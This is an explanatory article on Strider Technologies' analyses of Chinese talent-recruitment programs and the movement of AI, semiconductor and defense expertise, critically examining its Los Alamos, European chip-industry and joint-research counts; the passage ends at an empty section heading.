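# Strider Technologies on Chinese talent programs and the movement of AI and semiconductor expertise

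## Strider and the recruitment system it describes

Strider Technologies is an American company that collects publicly available records, analyzes them with software and sells the results to companies, governments and research institutions. Much of its work concerns China. Its analysts argue that the Chinese state runs an organized system for finding scientists and engineers abroad and bringing them, or what they know, to China, and that artificial intelligence and semiconductors are among the fields most in demand. The company's director of global intelligence, Tim Khang (2025), gives the fullest account of that system in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The commission advises Congress, and its February 2025 hearing dealt with Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing launched in 2015.

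### The company and its customers

Twin brothers Greg and Eric Levesque founded Strider in May 2019 with Mike Brown, its chief technology officer, TechBuzz News reported when the company raised $45 million. Greg Levesque, the chief executive, had worked for the U.S.-China Business Council and co-founded an earlier intelligence firm, according to his Aspen Security Forum speaker biography, *Greg Levesque*. Eric Levesque had led technology investments for Oman's sovereign fund. *Brothers in Business*, a 2024 profile by the Huntsman School of Business, where both studied, puts the company's value at more than $400 million. Olsen's *Strider Technologies, Founded by Aggies Greg and Eric Levesque* reports that it has nearly 350 employees and that its customers include seven of the ten largest Fortune 500 companies. Both profiles come from the brothers' old university, and the figures presumably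 come from the company.

Strider sells its service by subscription. In an April 2026 press release, it said it helps customers with the risks of state-sponsored intellectual property theft, targeted recruitment of their staff, and business partners with unwelcome ties. The service includes vetting individuals. Strider (2025) announced a partnership with DIANA, NATO's program for defense start-ups, that included assessing people who wanted to join the program.

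Strider uses open-source data, which here means papers, patents, CVs, company records and the notices that Chinese ministries, cities and universities put online. A paper gives an author's name, employer and co-authors, a patent links the same name to a technology, and a university's announcement may list that name among the winners of a government award. Together, these records can show where a person trained, what the person works on and who has paid for it. Linking records in the same way across a whole workforce or body of literature produces a count, such as the 1.1 million employees of large non-Chinese companies whose skills, in Strider's analysis, match a Chinese list of wanted technologies. These profiles and counts are reliable only if the records are linked correctly. Two engineers can share a name, and an affiliation printed on a paper can be honorary or years out of date. Strider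 treats its matching methods as proprietary, so outsiders cannot work out how often it errs.

Strider makes money from the threat it reports, and US government agencies are among its customers. OrangeSlices AI's *State Department Bureau of Administration awards contract to data intelligence provider Strider* records an order worth about $1.88 million, with one bidder. Govly's *Award for Strider Supply Chain Intelligence Subscription* (2026) reports that the US Army bought a subscription to Strider's supply chain product in May 2026 on terms that excluded other brands. Rules that require institutions to look for foreign ties also create demand for software that finds them. OrangeSlices AI's *Strider secures NOAA Foreign Interference Risk Management Tool support contract* reports that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration agreed to pay about $658,000 over four years for a tool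 to help it comply with National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, a directive on research security. Khang asked Congress for disclosure rules that go further than the memorandum.

Khang's testimony carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the author's alone, though it is on Strider's letterhead and uses Strider's data. A company that sells warnings has little reason to publish searches that find nothing, so Strider's commercial interest affects which findings reach the public, though it does not make those findings false.

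### Hiring, talent programs, joint research and theft

Four activities tend to run together in this debate, and the law treats them very differently.

Chinese firms, like American ones, hire engineers through ordinary job offers. US officials say in *Tech war*, a 2023 Reuters investigation in the South China Morning Post, that poaching talent in the United States is not illegal.

In a talent program, a government ministry, province or city offers an expert abroad money, a post or research funds, usually under a contract. Taking part is not in itself a crime, but some US agencies bar their own staff and researchers they fund from joining. The same officials say university researchers risk breaking the law if they take US government research money without disclosing a Chinese affiliation, illegally share proprietary information, or violate export controls, the legal limits on sending goods,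 software or technical knowledge to certain countries or users.

Joint research doesn't require anyone to move or change employer. Scientists at two institutions work on a problem together and publish the results openly, though they may also pick up unpublished know-how from each other. Theft of secrets means taking protected information without the owner's permission, which is a crime whether or not a talent program is involved.

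The four can overlap. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China, so an ordinary job there can be unlawful even if no secrets are shared. A spokesperson for the National Counterintelligence and Security Center also gave Reuters a strategic argument for looking at all four together, which is that hiring the expert is often as good as acquiring the technology. That may well be true, but it concerns national advantage and gives no grounds for suspecting the expert. Khang lists "talent acquisition, and outright theft" together as means by which Chinese industry advanced, and a reader who does not separate them will mistake evidence of recruitment for evidence of crime.

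### The Thousand Talents Program and Qiming

The best-known talent program is the Thousand Talents Program, which the Chinese government began in 2008 to attract established scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs from abroad. A youth branch for scientists under 40 followed in 2011. The standard award for a full-time recruit was a one-off payment of 1 million yuan (roughly $150,000), and the host institution usually added a salary and a laboratory. Young recruits got 500,000 yuan and a research subsidy of 1 to 3 million yuan. A part-time track let experts keep their posts abroad and spend as little as two months a year in China. Such arrangements raise the question of disclosure because the recruit has two employers and perhaps two sets of grants.

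China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security reported that the program had attracted 5,208 people by 2015. National and local programs together recruited at least 60,000 people from overseas between 2008 and 2016, according to Khang, who takes the figure from *Hunting the Phoenix*, a 2020 report by Alex Joske for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. By those figures, the program that gets nearly all the attention accounted for about a tenth of the recruits.

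The ministry stopped publishing aggregate figures around 2017, so no later totals exist for comparison. From 2018, as US investigators took an interest in the participants, Chinese institutions stopped promoting the program and the public lists of recipients disappeared. In 2019 the government merged the program into the High-End Foreign Experts Recruitment Plan.

Recruitment continued under other names. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023, spoke to three people with knowledge of the matter, and concluded that the main replacement was Qiming ("Enlightenment"), a program under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The South China Morning Post reports that Qiming covers fields including semiconductors and typically offers signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000), along with help buying a home. The program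 does not publish its recipients' names, and central government websites do not mention it. One source said that most of those selected had studied at top American universities.

Cities and headhunters compete to supply the candidates. Huzhou, in Zhejiang province, offered employers up to 1.5 million yuan for a successful referral. One recruitment firm advertised for help finding 5,000 overseas researchers and promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone whose candidate was accepted.

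The city of Wenzhou says it can invest up to 200 million yuan in a single recruit under Kunpeng, a provincial program. Yet in 2022 the local party department in charge of personnel set aside only 85 million yuan for Kunpeng and similar programs combined. Other budgets may contribute and the spending may be spread over years, but the advertised maximum is no guide to what a typical recruit gets.

Not everyone who receives an offer moves to China. Zhuji, a small city in the same province, reported in October 2022 that it had more than 200 applicants, mainly for Qiming, and that only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had come back to China. It did not say how many had succeeded, so the share who returned is unknown. Reuters could not establish how many people Qiming had recruited in total. Two of Reuters' sources said that many Chinese chip experts overseas were wary of returning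 because of the political environment and China's lagging chip industry. Some scientists feared that they would lose opportunities elsewhere or face a US investigation if they joined the program. The sources said that Chinese chip companies would in some cases offer such people jobs at their overseas operations.

### Khang's account, step by step

Khang, who worked in China's recruitment industry in the 2010s, argues that these programs are the visible part of a larger system that the Communist Party plans centrally and many organizations carry out.

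The recruitment system Khang describes starts with a 190-page technology roadmap, issued in 2015 by the committee in charge of Made in China 2025. By Khang's count, it details almost 1,800 technologies in ten sectors. Khang calls them targets for "systematic acquisition through large-scale technology and talent transfer". The language quoted from the roadmap itself is milder, describing it as a way to "guide market and social resources" and a reference for government and industry. An industrial plan that names the technologies a country wants to master is not necessarily a guide to recruiting foreign experts. Khang argues from experience that recruiters use it as one, because people whose visible expertise matches the roadmap are much more likely to hear from them.

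The Chinese Academy of Personnel Sciences studies talent policy for the party, and Khang credits it with helping to develop the Thousand Talents Program. Its researchers have evaluated a provincial talent program, examined what holds back headhunting agencies in Shanghai, and considered how China should respond to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that subsidizes chip manufacturing. Khang links this work to several policy changes: easier visas for recruits of local programs from 2012 to 2017, more than 300 business parks with subsidized housing for young returnees from 2015, a shift in 2016 toward using big data to find candidates, and permanent residence for recruits' families in 2019. The academy's influence on these changes is less certain than the changes themselves. Khang cites Baidu Baike, a user-edited online encyclopedia, for the academy's standing as the national center in this field.

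Private companies do much of the recruiting. In 2021 the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce set up a committee of about 150 leaders from the recruitment business. The federation belongs to the United Front, the network through which the party works with people and organizations outside it, at home and abroad. The chief executive of BOSS Zhipin, which claims to be China's largest hiring platform, chairs the committee, and executives of two big rivals, Liepin and Zhaopin, sit on it. Khang has seen recruiters from member firms approach employees of Western companies hundreds of times, and believes the arrangement gives the party "plausible deniability".

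The account is weakest on whether the committee directs companies' recruiting. Khang concedes that there is nothing inherently nefarious about companies competing for talent, and a large hiring platform would contact foreign engineers whether or not its chief executive sat on a party-linked committee. Showing that the committee directs this recruiting would require evidence of an instruction, a payment or a quota passing from it to a firm, and the testimony contains none.

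The China Association for Science and Technology runs the HOME program ("Help Our Motherland through Elite Intellectual Resources from Overseas") for experts who do not want to move to China. Since 2014, the association has opened bases near places such as Silicon Valley and Boston. Participants can keep their jobs abroad and exchange technology for a stake in a Chinese company that commercializes it. Whether this is lawful depends on who owns the technology, since inventors may sell their own technology but not their employer's.

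The association's last national figures, from around 2017, are the closest thing to a record of results in the testimony. By then, the program had received at least 8,651 overseas science and technology personnel at its centers in China and held 1,012 matchmaking events. It had negotiated more than 5,928 start-up projects, of which 1,267, about a fifth, moved to China. At least 145 people went on to the Thousand Talents Program. The association was counting its own successes, and its figures do not include how many of the start-ups survived or had advanced technology to bring.

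Provincial branches still publish some numbers. The Guangdong branch reported 762 "outstanding talents" introduced in 2024, along with 117 "overseas intelligence activities". That phrase very probably refers to HOME program events rather than espionage, because the program's Chinese name, *Haizhi*, means roughly "overseas intellect".

The last step involves overseas talent workstations, organizations abroad that Chinese authorities pay a base fee and a performance bonus to identify and recruit people. Khang says there are hundreds of them. The testimony's example is the China-US Technology Innovation Center, a nonprofit near Atlanta founded in 2015. It serves around a dozen Chinese city governments, holds recruitment events and introduces entrepreneurs to state-backed investors. Khang says it regularly writes to engineers and scientists at American companies and universities to invite them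 to its events and WeChat group. Khang thinks this raises the risk of technology transfer and theft, but describes no theft. Of all the steps, this one comes closest to showing direct state involvement, because the authorities pay bonuses for recruiting.

Unfortunately, nobody outside Strider can read the document behind it. The payment terms come from rules that the city of Nantong issued in 2017 and that are no longer online. According to Khang's footnote, the rules survive only in Strider's internal holdings. The same is true of the Atlanta center's web pages, the evaluation of the provincial talent program, and the 2017 publication behind the claims about visas and business parks. Chinese institutions do take such pages down, so an archive of saved copies is useful. But readers have to trust Strider for the wording, the translation and the surrounding text. Publishing the saved copies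 would solve this problem.

The evidence would have a second limit even if every page were back online. Policy documents are good evidence of what officials want and will pay for, but they cannot establish that the people who came were the ones China needed, or that China would have fallen behind without them. Khang discusses DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that startled the industry in January 2025, whose founder says its core team is made up entirely of graduates of Chinese universities. Khang reads this as a sign that decades of recruitment have produced an ecosystem able to grow its own talent. It is equally consistent with the view that China's universities, rather than recruitment, produced that talent.

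### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In its 2026 blog post *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Strider interprets Beijing's plan for 2026 to 2030 as keeping foreign recruitment near the center of technology policy. The plan proposes a "world-class talent engine" that would offer leading experts research autonomy, internationally competitive pay and good working conditions. It also proposes an immigration system for high-tech talent.

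The post also describes a "New Thousand Talents Program", through which the city of Beijing would recruit 1,000 top scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe, in AI, information technology, synthetic biology and advanced materials. The program was still a proposal when Strider wrote. Strider suggests that it has a municipal label because its planners remember what drew attention to the national program. That is plausible but a guess about motive, and Chinese cities and provinces have run their own talent programs for years.

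Local governments in China already offer financial incentives to recruit people from abroad. Shenzhen gives qualified returnees tax breaks and subsidies worth more than $700,000, and some Shanghai districts pay living allowances of up to nearly $300,000 to people with doctorates who have held senior posts abroad.

Strider attributes the urgency to a shortage of workers. It cites a shortfall of about 700,000 in semiconductors in 2024 and a demand for nearly six million AI professionals by 2030, and argues that China must recruit abroad because no domestic training system could close such gaps in five years. But the talent programs are too small to close them either. The 60,000 people recruited through all the programs over nine years would fill less than a tenth of the chip shortage alone, and a program for 1,000 scientists would make almost no difference. (The 700,000 figure is uncertain.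 A Chinese government think tank and the country's chip industry association had forecast a gap of about 200,000 for 2023, and a real shortage is unlikely to have more than tripled in a year.) Elite recruitment makes better sense as a search for a few people who can lead a laboratory or solve a particular manufacturing problem.

Much of the current movement may have little to do with any program. Strider reports that the number of recent Chinese graduates returning from foreign universities has more than doubled since 2018. In a LinkedIn survey, 59% of Chinese doctoral students abroad planned to go home, up from 38% a year earlier. The causes Strider lists include tighter immigration policy, poor relations between the two countries, and a political climate in which some Chinese-born researchers feel held back. A student who returns for those reasons and joins a Chinese AI company at the market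 wage has not been recruited by a talent program.

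## Tracing careers from Los Alamos and European chip companies

Strider's analysts trace careers to find out who went to China, since policy documents show only what Chinese officials want. They pick one institution abroad, find people who worked there and follow their later jobs, noting who entered a talent program and who went on to work with China's armed forces or defense companies.

The method first appeared in Strider's *Quantum Dragon* (2019), which examined a quantum physics department at the University of Science and Technology of China. Of the 29 scientists on the department's faculty list, 13 had trained at Heidelberg University in Germany, and Strider says talent programs brought all 13 back to China. However, the names in the report's charts suggest that the 13 include Matthias Weidemüller, Heidelberg's dean of physics, who took a part-time chair in China but was not returning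 there.

The quantum study has good evidence that some people planned their return before they left. Pan Jianwei, who led the Chinese group, told a magazine in 2018 that its members in Heidelberg had "a very serious agreement, or say a promise" to go home. That supports Strider's claim that China sends scientists abroad to learn and then come back. It also suggests that the talent programs helped pay for a return these scientists had already promised, rather than persuading them to return.

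Strider also found that Pan's university had signed research agreements with state-owned defense companies, and argues that these conflict with Pan's public statements. Pan had told the Washington Post that the team does fundamental research and publishes it, and that any later military use was "out of our control". Strider says it is not suggesting that anyone in the study did anything illegal. It repeats that disclaimer in its next and best-known study, which is about an American weapons laboratory.

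### The Los Alamos count

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear warheads for the US Department of Energy, but it also does a great deal of other science and has long hired foreign researchers. In March 2017 the journalist Stephen Chen reported in *America's hidden role in Chinese weapons research* that so many of its scientists had returned to China that people called them the "Los Alamos club". Chen wrote that their number was unknown, and Strider set out to find it. Greg Levesque, Strider's chief executive, told Federal News Network that the company's software collected and sifted the records in the original Chinese, and that the club was much larger than expected.

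Strider's *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) identifies at least 162 scientists who worked at the laboratory and returned to China between 1987 and 2021, an average of fewer than five a year. Fifteen had been permanent staff, 98 postdoctoral researchers and 49 visiting scholars. The Thousand Talents Program recruited 59 of them, 42 through its youth branch. Most of these joined after the youth branch opened, and the report's chart peaks at ten a year.

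The one percentage the report prints in large type, 79.6%, is the share of permanent staff and postdoctoral researchers who entered talent programs (90 of 113). Strider leaves out the 49 visiting scholars, which is arguably reasonable because visiting scholars often have jobs at home to return to. If none of them had joined a program, the share for the whole club of 162 would be about 56%. At least one did, so the true share is somewhat higher, but the report does not give it.

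The 90 also include 31 people in programs other than Thousand Talents, a very broad category. Strider says China has more than 470 talent programs, some run by a single institution for its own staff. Its source for that number is a proposal by the Jiu San Society, one of China's minor political parties, which complained that there were too many such titles. If most scientists who get a good academic post in China also get a title of some kind, 79.6% may be quite ordinary.

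The fields Strider describes are mainly military: hypersonic flight, warheads that penetrate deep into the ground, jet engines, drones and quieter submarines. Strider does not include AI and barely mentions semiconductors. The study offers no evidence that Los Alamos alumni have moved AI expertise to China, but it matters to the AI debate as the fullest demonstration of the method.

Chen Shiyi, a turbulence specialist who spent the 1990s at Los Alamos, is the central figure. Chen later directed a Peking University laboratory that, according to Strider, played a key role in China's hypersonic glide vehicle. From 2015 to 2020 Chen was president of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, where at least 15 Los Alamos alumni now work. Strider presents this as state recruitment, and Shenzhen did honor Chen as a "Talent Ambassador". But many of the recruits already knew Chen,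 and any university president might hire former colleagues.

Several of the people profiled had left Los Alamos long before they moved to China. Chen Shiyi went to Johns Hopkins University first. An aerodynamics specialist left the laboratory in 1998 and joined a Chinese aircraft company in 2011. The specialist's knowledge by then came from work done in the years between as well as from Los Alamos.

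### From a laboratory job to a warhead patent

To show that a former Los Alamos scientist brought knowledge from the laboratory to China's military, Strider would need evidence that the person worked at the laboratory, went to China, entered a talent program (if the program is to be credited), did defense research, and used specific American knowledge in that research. Strider has less evidence for the later steps, both for the whole group and in its most detailed case.

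| Step | All the returnees | The warhead patent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked at Los Alamos | 162 | Postdoctoral researcher from 2000 to 2003, perhaps employed until 2005 |
| Returned to China | 162 | 2006 |
| Entered a talent program | At least 90 of the 113 staff and postdoctoral researchers | Strider names no program |
| Did defense research | At least 13, not counting those at the Shenzhen university | Filed a defense patent in 2007, which Strider sources to a university profile |
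| Used specific knowledge from Los Alamos | No count | "Likely", in Strider's judgment |

The patent case concerns a staff scientist and a postdoctoral researcher the scientist sponsored. In 2004 and 2005, the staff scientist led a project for the Energy and Defense departments on superhard noses for deep-penetrating warheads. The researcher returned to China in 2006 and filed a national defense patent the next year for an "ultra-thick penetrating warhead". Strider concludes that the researcher "likely leveraged or replicated" work from Los Alamos.

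The researcher may have left in 2003, before the warhead project began. Strider has some information that the job lasted until 2005, but it does not place the researcher on the project, and it says postdoctoral researchers have no access to the laboratory's most sensitive work. Some of the ideas were also public, as the staff scientist wrote in a Los Alamos journal in 2004 that superhard materials looked highly promising for high-speed penetration.

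Showing that the patent used the laboratory's work would require comparing the two. Strider cites a profile on a Sichuan University website, which can show that a patent exists but not what is in it. China keeps defense patents secret, so the text may be unavailable. The remaining evidence is the similar subject and the order of events. Levesque made much the same point on the radio, saying the timeline "certainly would suggest" that the researcher took what they had learned. That may be so, but two people who specialize in the same superhard materials could also arrive at the same application separately, and nothing in the report rules that out.

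According to the body of Strider's report, the researcher heads a laboratory that Sichuan University runs jointly with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. The report's summary makes a stronger claim, describing the researcher as "affiliated with" the academy. The Washington Times (2022) went further, writing that the researcher "currently works" there.

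Levesque and Strider's marketing also describe the whole group in stronger terms than the report does. The report says that the 162 returned to support "a variety of domestic research and development" programs and concludes that some individuals "may be applying" knowledge from US-funded work. In a radio interview, Levesque described all of them (he gave the number as 163) as helping to advance Chinese military programs. Strider's *Los Alamos to the PRC*, a marketing page, calls them a "hidden network" and the recruitment "covert", although the company found them in public records.

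Strider has evidence of defense work beyond the patent. It links at least seven alumni outside the Shenzhen university to the nuclear weapons academy. Another, an unnamed former staff member, received about $1.8 million from US military research offices between 2009 and 2015 for work on advanced materials. Strider says this person also led a 390-million-yuan project for China's Central Military Commission while doing that research. That would be a much more direct link than the patent, because both militaries would have been funding the same expert in the same field. The page with this case and the counts of 13 and seven has no footnotes, although most of the report is heavily footnoted.

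American officials neither confirmed nor disputed the findings. Los Alamos referred The Washington Times to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which did not immediately respond. The Energy Department said national security required "fierce protection of critical technology" and listed steps it had taken, such as closer vetting. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Strider draws on the scientists' public writings and statements but includes no responses from them to its conclusions.

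### The IC-Forum and AutoRock

Strider's *Europe in the Crosshairs*, published in 2023, applies the method to semiconductors. It counts 30,000 job moves from European technology companies to Chinese ones and follows a few named engineers. They met through the European Chinese Microelectronics Professional Forum, or IC-Forum, a club for Chinese chip specialists working in Europe. The forum belonged to a federation of more than 60 professional associations that Strider places within the United Front.

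At its peak the IC-Forum had nearly 200 members. By 2019, 101 had returned to China, and just over 15% of those, or about 16 people, had entered the Thousand Talents Program. Some of the other 85 or so may have had help from a lesser program.

The IC-Forum also gives a rough idea of how many people stayed, which the Los Alamos study does not. About half the members returned, and Strider says the others remain in Europe. The fraction is approximate because it is based on peak membership rather than everyone who ever joined. It also can't be generalized to all Chinese engineers in Europe, because the club existed partly to help members go home and start businesses, and presumably attracted people who were already considering doing so.

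Jin Xing, who founded the IC-Forum in 2004, has the best-documented career. Jin moved to Belgium in 1996 and spent three years at IMEC, a leading chip research center. In 1999 Jin became chief engineer for automotive electronics at a Dutch semiconductor company. Bits&Chips' *Chinese tech expats in Europe are on a mission* identifies the company as NXP. Between 2003 and 2010 Jin led at least seven delegations to China, and on one in 2009 urged the members to "serve the country and return to China to start businesses".

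Jin returned to China in 2010. The following year, Jin set up an automotive chip center under the Chinese Academy of Sciences and recruited at least six people from a team in Europe. AutoRock followed in 2013. It makes digital instrument clusters, the screens that replace dashboard dials. Seven of the 14 new Chinese electric vehicles at the 2015 Shanghai motor show had them.

By Jin's account, the European employers took steps to stop returning engineers from taking intellectual property with them. Jin later joked that the companies could not stop anyone from bringing back "the knowledge and experience in my head". An employer can keep its drawings and source code, and can sue over trade secrets. But an engineer who has spent a decade designing car electronics knows which approaches fail, how to run a test program and whom to hire, and can generally use that experience lawfully in the next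 job. The companies probably could have kept that experience in the Netherlands only by persuading Jin to stay.

It is less clear how much of this the Chinese state planned. Strider argues that AutoRock's ownership shows the state supported the company "years before its formation." Jin holds 30.6%, a research institute where Jin had worked holds 15.7%, and local government bodies and individual investors hold the rest. But those shares only show who backed the company once it existed. The academy's automotive chip center, which opened two years earlier, is better evidence of early support.

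These researchers joined the talent programs late in their careers. Strider dates Jin's selection to the years after Jin's return. Another member, Ren Qiwei, left a Dutch chip company in 2006 to work at a research center in China and entered the Thousand Talents Program in 2011. The program did not exist in 2006, so it must have rewarded a move that Ren had already made.

Bits&Chips reports that China's Foreign Ministry rejected the conclusions and said the country's exchange of talent "is no different from other countries". That is a fair description of an engineer changing jobs, but not of a party-linked network that encourages people to return as a service to the nation. Readers who want to check Strider's evidence for the network have to email the company for the sources.

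### Those who stayed abroad

Strider's Los Alamos list includes only the 162 scientists who returned to China. Strider does not say how many Chinese scientists worked at the laboratory and stayed in the United States, so the share who left can't be calculated. If 40 stayed, Los Alamos lost four-fifths of its Chinese scientists, which would be alarming. If 1,600 stayed, it lost about one in eleven, which would be unremarkable.

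Many scientists of Chinese origin made careers in American defense research. The South China Morning Post reviewed the winners of an annual prize for Asian-American engineers, which began in 2002, and found that they came largely from defense contractors and Energy Department laboratories such as Los Alamos. Their numbers have since fallen rapidly.

Returns to China were also rising overall, according to a 2026 working paper. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a summary by Stanford's center on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), reports that 31 scientists who published in elite journals moved back to China in 2004 and 1,409 did so in 2022. Even so, about 83% of Chinese citizens with recent US doctorates in science and engineering were still in the United States five years later. Strider would probably have found a rising number of returnees in the 2010s at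 almost any large American laboratory, whether or not Beijing had targeted it.

Strider's percentage is the share of returnees who had a talent award, so it also doesn't show whether the awards brought them back. Testing that would require comparing the return rate of scientists who were offered an award with the rate for similar scientists who were not. If a program gave awards to everyone who was already coming home, Strider's figure would be 100% even though the program hadn't recruited anyone.

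At least ten of the visiting scholars and postdoctoral researchers came to Los Alamos on a Chinese government scholarship that required them by contract to return to China. Levesque accepts that others came to the United States to study, found work at the laboratory and stayed for decades before anyone recruited them. The case that recruitment caused the returns is strongest for the permanent staff, 13 of whom entered the Thousand Talents Program, because they had secure jobs to give up. Postdoctoral jobs are temporary, so for those researchers the award may have determined only where they worked next.

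*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023), published in *Science*, compares 399 scientists who accepted an award in the first four rounds of the Thousand Talents Program's youth branch with 73 who turned one down. The same branch took 42 of Strider's Los Alamos returnees. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, those who declined had published more (2.93 papers a year against 2.39) and had much larger grants, and 89% of them already had faculty posts abroad, against 14% of those who accepted. The program attracted very good scientists, most of whom did not yet have their own laboratory, but tended to miss the best established ones.

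The researchers then matched each returnee with a scientist of similar education and early record who had stayed in academia abroad. After the move, the returnees published 27% more papers than their matches. They published 144% more papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. With funding and team size held equal, that lead shrank to about 40%, so most of it was associated with the money and staff that the scientists obtained in China. These results suggest that the resources returnees find in China matter at least as much as what they bring from America, which Strider's account emphasizes.

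The study's matching on education and publications cannot account for ambition or family reasons for moving, and its paper counts reveal nothing about weapons or chip factories. Because everyone in the first comparison had an offer, Shi and colleagues cannot say how many of the 399 would have gone home without one.

The 2026 working paper supports Strider on another point, that a returnee's skill spreads to other scientists. When scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors first worked with a returnee, the citation-measured quality of their own work rose by about 8% that year and by about 15% after three years. This is what Jin called "knowledge and experience" spreading through open science, where theft is not at issue. The effect was strong in chemistry and physics and weak or absent in the life sciences.

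Strider could make a similar comparison for Los Alamos using the kinds of records it already uses. It would have to list everyone from China who held a postdoctoral post there in a given year, such as 2010, and track both those who stayed and those who left. Doing the same for a laboratory with no weapons work would show whether Los Alamos lost a larger proportion of these researchers.

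## Counting job moves and joint papers in chips and AI

Career tracing covers a few hundred people at most. Strider also publishes much larger figures, which get more attention but are harder to interpret because each uses a different unit: a change of employer, a match between a person's skills and a list, or a pair of names on a scientific paper.

### Job moves and joint research in chips

Strider's study of the European chip industry, which also traced the IC-Forum's members, has the largest count of job moves. It counted more than 30,000 people who left top European technology companies for companies headquartered in China over 20 years, or about 1,500 a year.

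Strider does not say how many of the 30,000 were chip engineers. It says only that the European employers include "premier semiconductor firms", so the total could also include software developers and sales managers. The number of chip engineers must be smaller than 30,000, perhaps much smaller.

The 30,000 people may not all have moved to China, either. Huawei employs engineers in Munich, and someone who joined them from a German company in the same city would presumably count. A company worried about losing know-how may not care where the engineer now works. But Strider follows the figure with a sentence about talent programs and alumni associations that encourage experts to relocate, so a reader could easily conclude that 30,000 people relocated, many of them through such programs. Strider doesn't give a number for either group. The 101 IC-Forum members who returned to China would make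 up about a third of one percent of the total, so their careers are weak evidence about everyone else's.

Strider also doesn't say how many people moved from Chinese companies to European ones, or how many left the same European companies for American or Korean competitors. Without those figures, it's unclear whether 1,500 a year is a serious drain or the ordinary turnover of a very large industry.

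Strider counts more than 3,000 "instances of collaboration" in research between top European semiconductor companies and Chinese organizations over the same 20 years. Some of these organizations are linked to the Chinese government and military, but Strider does not count them separately. If Strider used the definition it later published for American research, which can count one paper as several instances, the 3,000 instances might come from only about 700 papers.

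### The 1.1 million matches

Khang's still larger figure of 1.1 million counts people whose expertise matches technologies in China's 2015 roadmap, not moves. Strider compared the almost 1,800 technologies in the roadmap with the expertise of people at the top 1,000 private companies outside China, which it chose by revenue, market value, number of employees and other factors. At least 1.1 million people matched, even with what Khang calls "the most conservative matching parameters".

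These people are possible targets. A match means only that someone knows about a technology China wanted in 2015, not that a recruiter has written to them or that they replied or took a job. The roadmap extends well beyond chips and AI, so many of the 1.1 million presumably work in neither. An average of 1,100 people per company isn't surprising, since the companies are among the world's largest and the list of technologies is so long.

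The figure could help a security manager decide which staff to brief. To measure recruitment, Strider would also need to know what share of the 1.1 million had heard from a Chinese recruiter and what share of those had left. Khang gives neither share.

### How one paper becomes twelve instances

*From Innovation to Weaponization*, published in October 2025, is Strider's biggest study of joint research. It finds that more than 500 American organizations have worked with institutes affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) since 2017, in more than 100,000 instances. Strider counts more than 50 Chinese bodies as PLA-affiliated: PLA research institutes, state-owned arms companies, and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities with close ties to the defense industry. Strider acknowledges that US policy does not prohibit such collaboration.

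An instance is one pairing of an author at an American organization with an author at a PLA-affiliated institute on one paper. A paper's total is therefore the number of authors at American organizations multiplied by the number at PLA-affiliated institutes. If three people at an American university write a paper with four at the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and two at a Chinese university outside Strider's category, the paper produces 12 instances. The two authors at the other Chinese university are not counted. Adding a graduate student from the American university to the author list would raise the total to 16 for the same research.

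Strider leaves out papers with 20 or more authors because the people on them are less likely to have really worked together. A paper with nine American and ten Harbin authors would count as 90 instances, and a paper with ten of each would count as none.

Strider chose this unit to capture how intense a collaboration is. If one American writes 20 papers with Chinese military researchers, a count of people would record only one American. That is a fair objection to counting people, but counting papers would also meet it, without giving extra weight to long author lists. Strider gives both numbers for the ten institutes with the most instances. The figures for six of them, with the ratio added, show how much the choice of unit matters.

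| Institute | Instances | Papers | Instances per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 22,794 | 4,668 | 4.9 |
| Beihang University | 16,584 | 4,189 | 4.0 |
| PLA General Hospital | 4,182 | 671 | 6.2 |
| PLA Army Medical University | 3,947 | 490 | 8.1 |
| Harbin Engineering University | 3,868 | 910 | 4.3 |
| PLA National University of Defense Technology | 2,680 | 756 | 3.5 |

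Of the ten institutes listed, a defense official would probably worry most about the National University of Defense Technology, which reports to China's Central Military Commission. The university ranks last by instances, behind a hospital and a medical school that each published fewer papers with Americans. Medical papers tend to have many authors, so counting instances makes medical research look larger than it is.

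The ten institutes account for about 96,000 instances and 21,700 papers, or roughly 2,600 papers a year. The number of papers is slightly lower if some have authors from two of the institutes, but it is still a lot of joint research. Nearly nine-tenths of the instances involve the Seven Sons, which mix civilian and defense work much more than an army laboratory does. According to Strider, defense research takes up roughly half of the Harbin Institute of Technology's budget, and the defense sector employs about three in ten of its graduates. Its defense ties are substantial, but a large part of its work is unrelated to defense.

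The papers' subjects matter more than their number. Some of Strider's examples are plainly of military interest, such as work on hypersonic vehicles and on radio links that resist jamming. Others are less clearly so, such as "high ductility strain-hardening cementitious composites", a concrete that bends before it breaks, which Strider lists under advanced materials. This concrete has military uses, as Strider says, but ordinary concrete does too. Strider describes each group of examples as "several" or "multiple" publications and does not say how many of the 100,000 instances belong to any group.

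Strider also gives no figure for AI's share of the joint papers, though it names AI first among the dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses, that appear in them. Computer science is one of the nine fields it searched. The closest example is a set of papers on "visual intelligence systems" that Americans wrote with researchers at Beihang and the National University of Defense Technology, which Strider connects to surveillance and target tracking. Better image recognition would help with both, as it would with medical scans and self-driving cars. Strider could probably calculate an AI share from its existing records, and that figure would be more useful to the debate about AI than the total.

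Co-authorship is also weak evidence that anyone passed on something secret. Strider acknowledges in its appendix that some co-authors never meet and only send separate sections to a lead author. It argues that a joint paper still shows, at a minimum, "a shared point of contact", and that such contacts can lead to recruitment later. This can happen, but Strider does not report how many of the American authors a Chinese institution later recruited.

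### A modest decline and an unexplained jump

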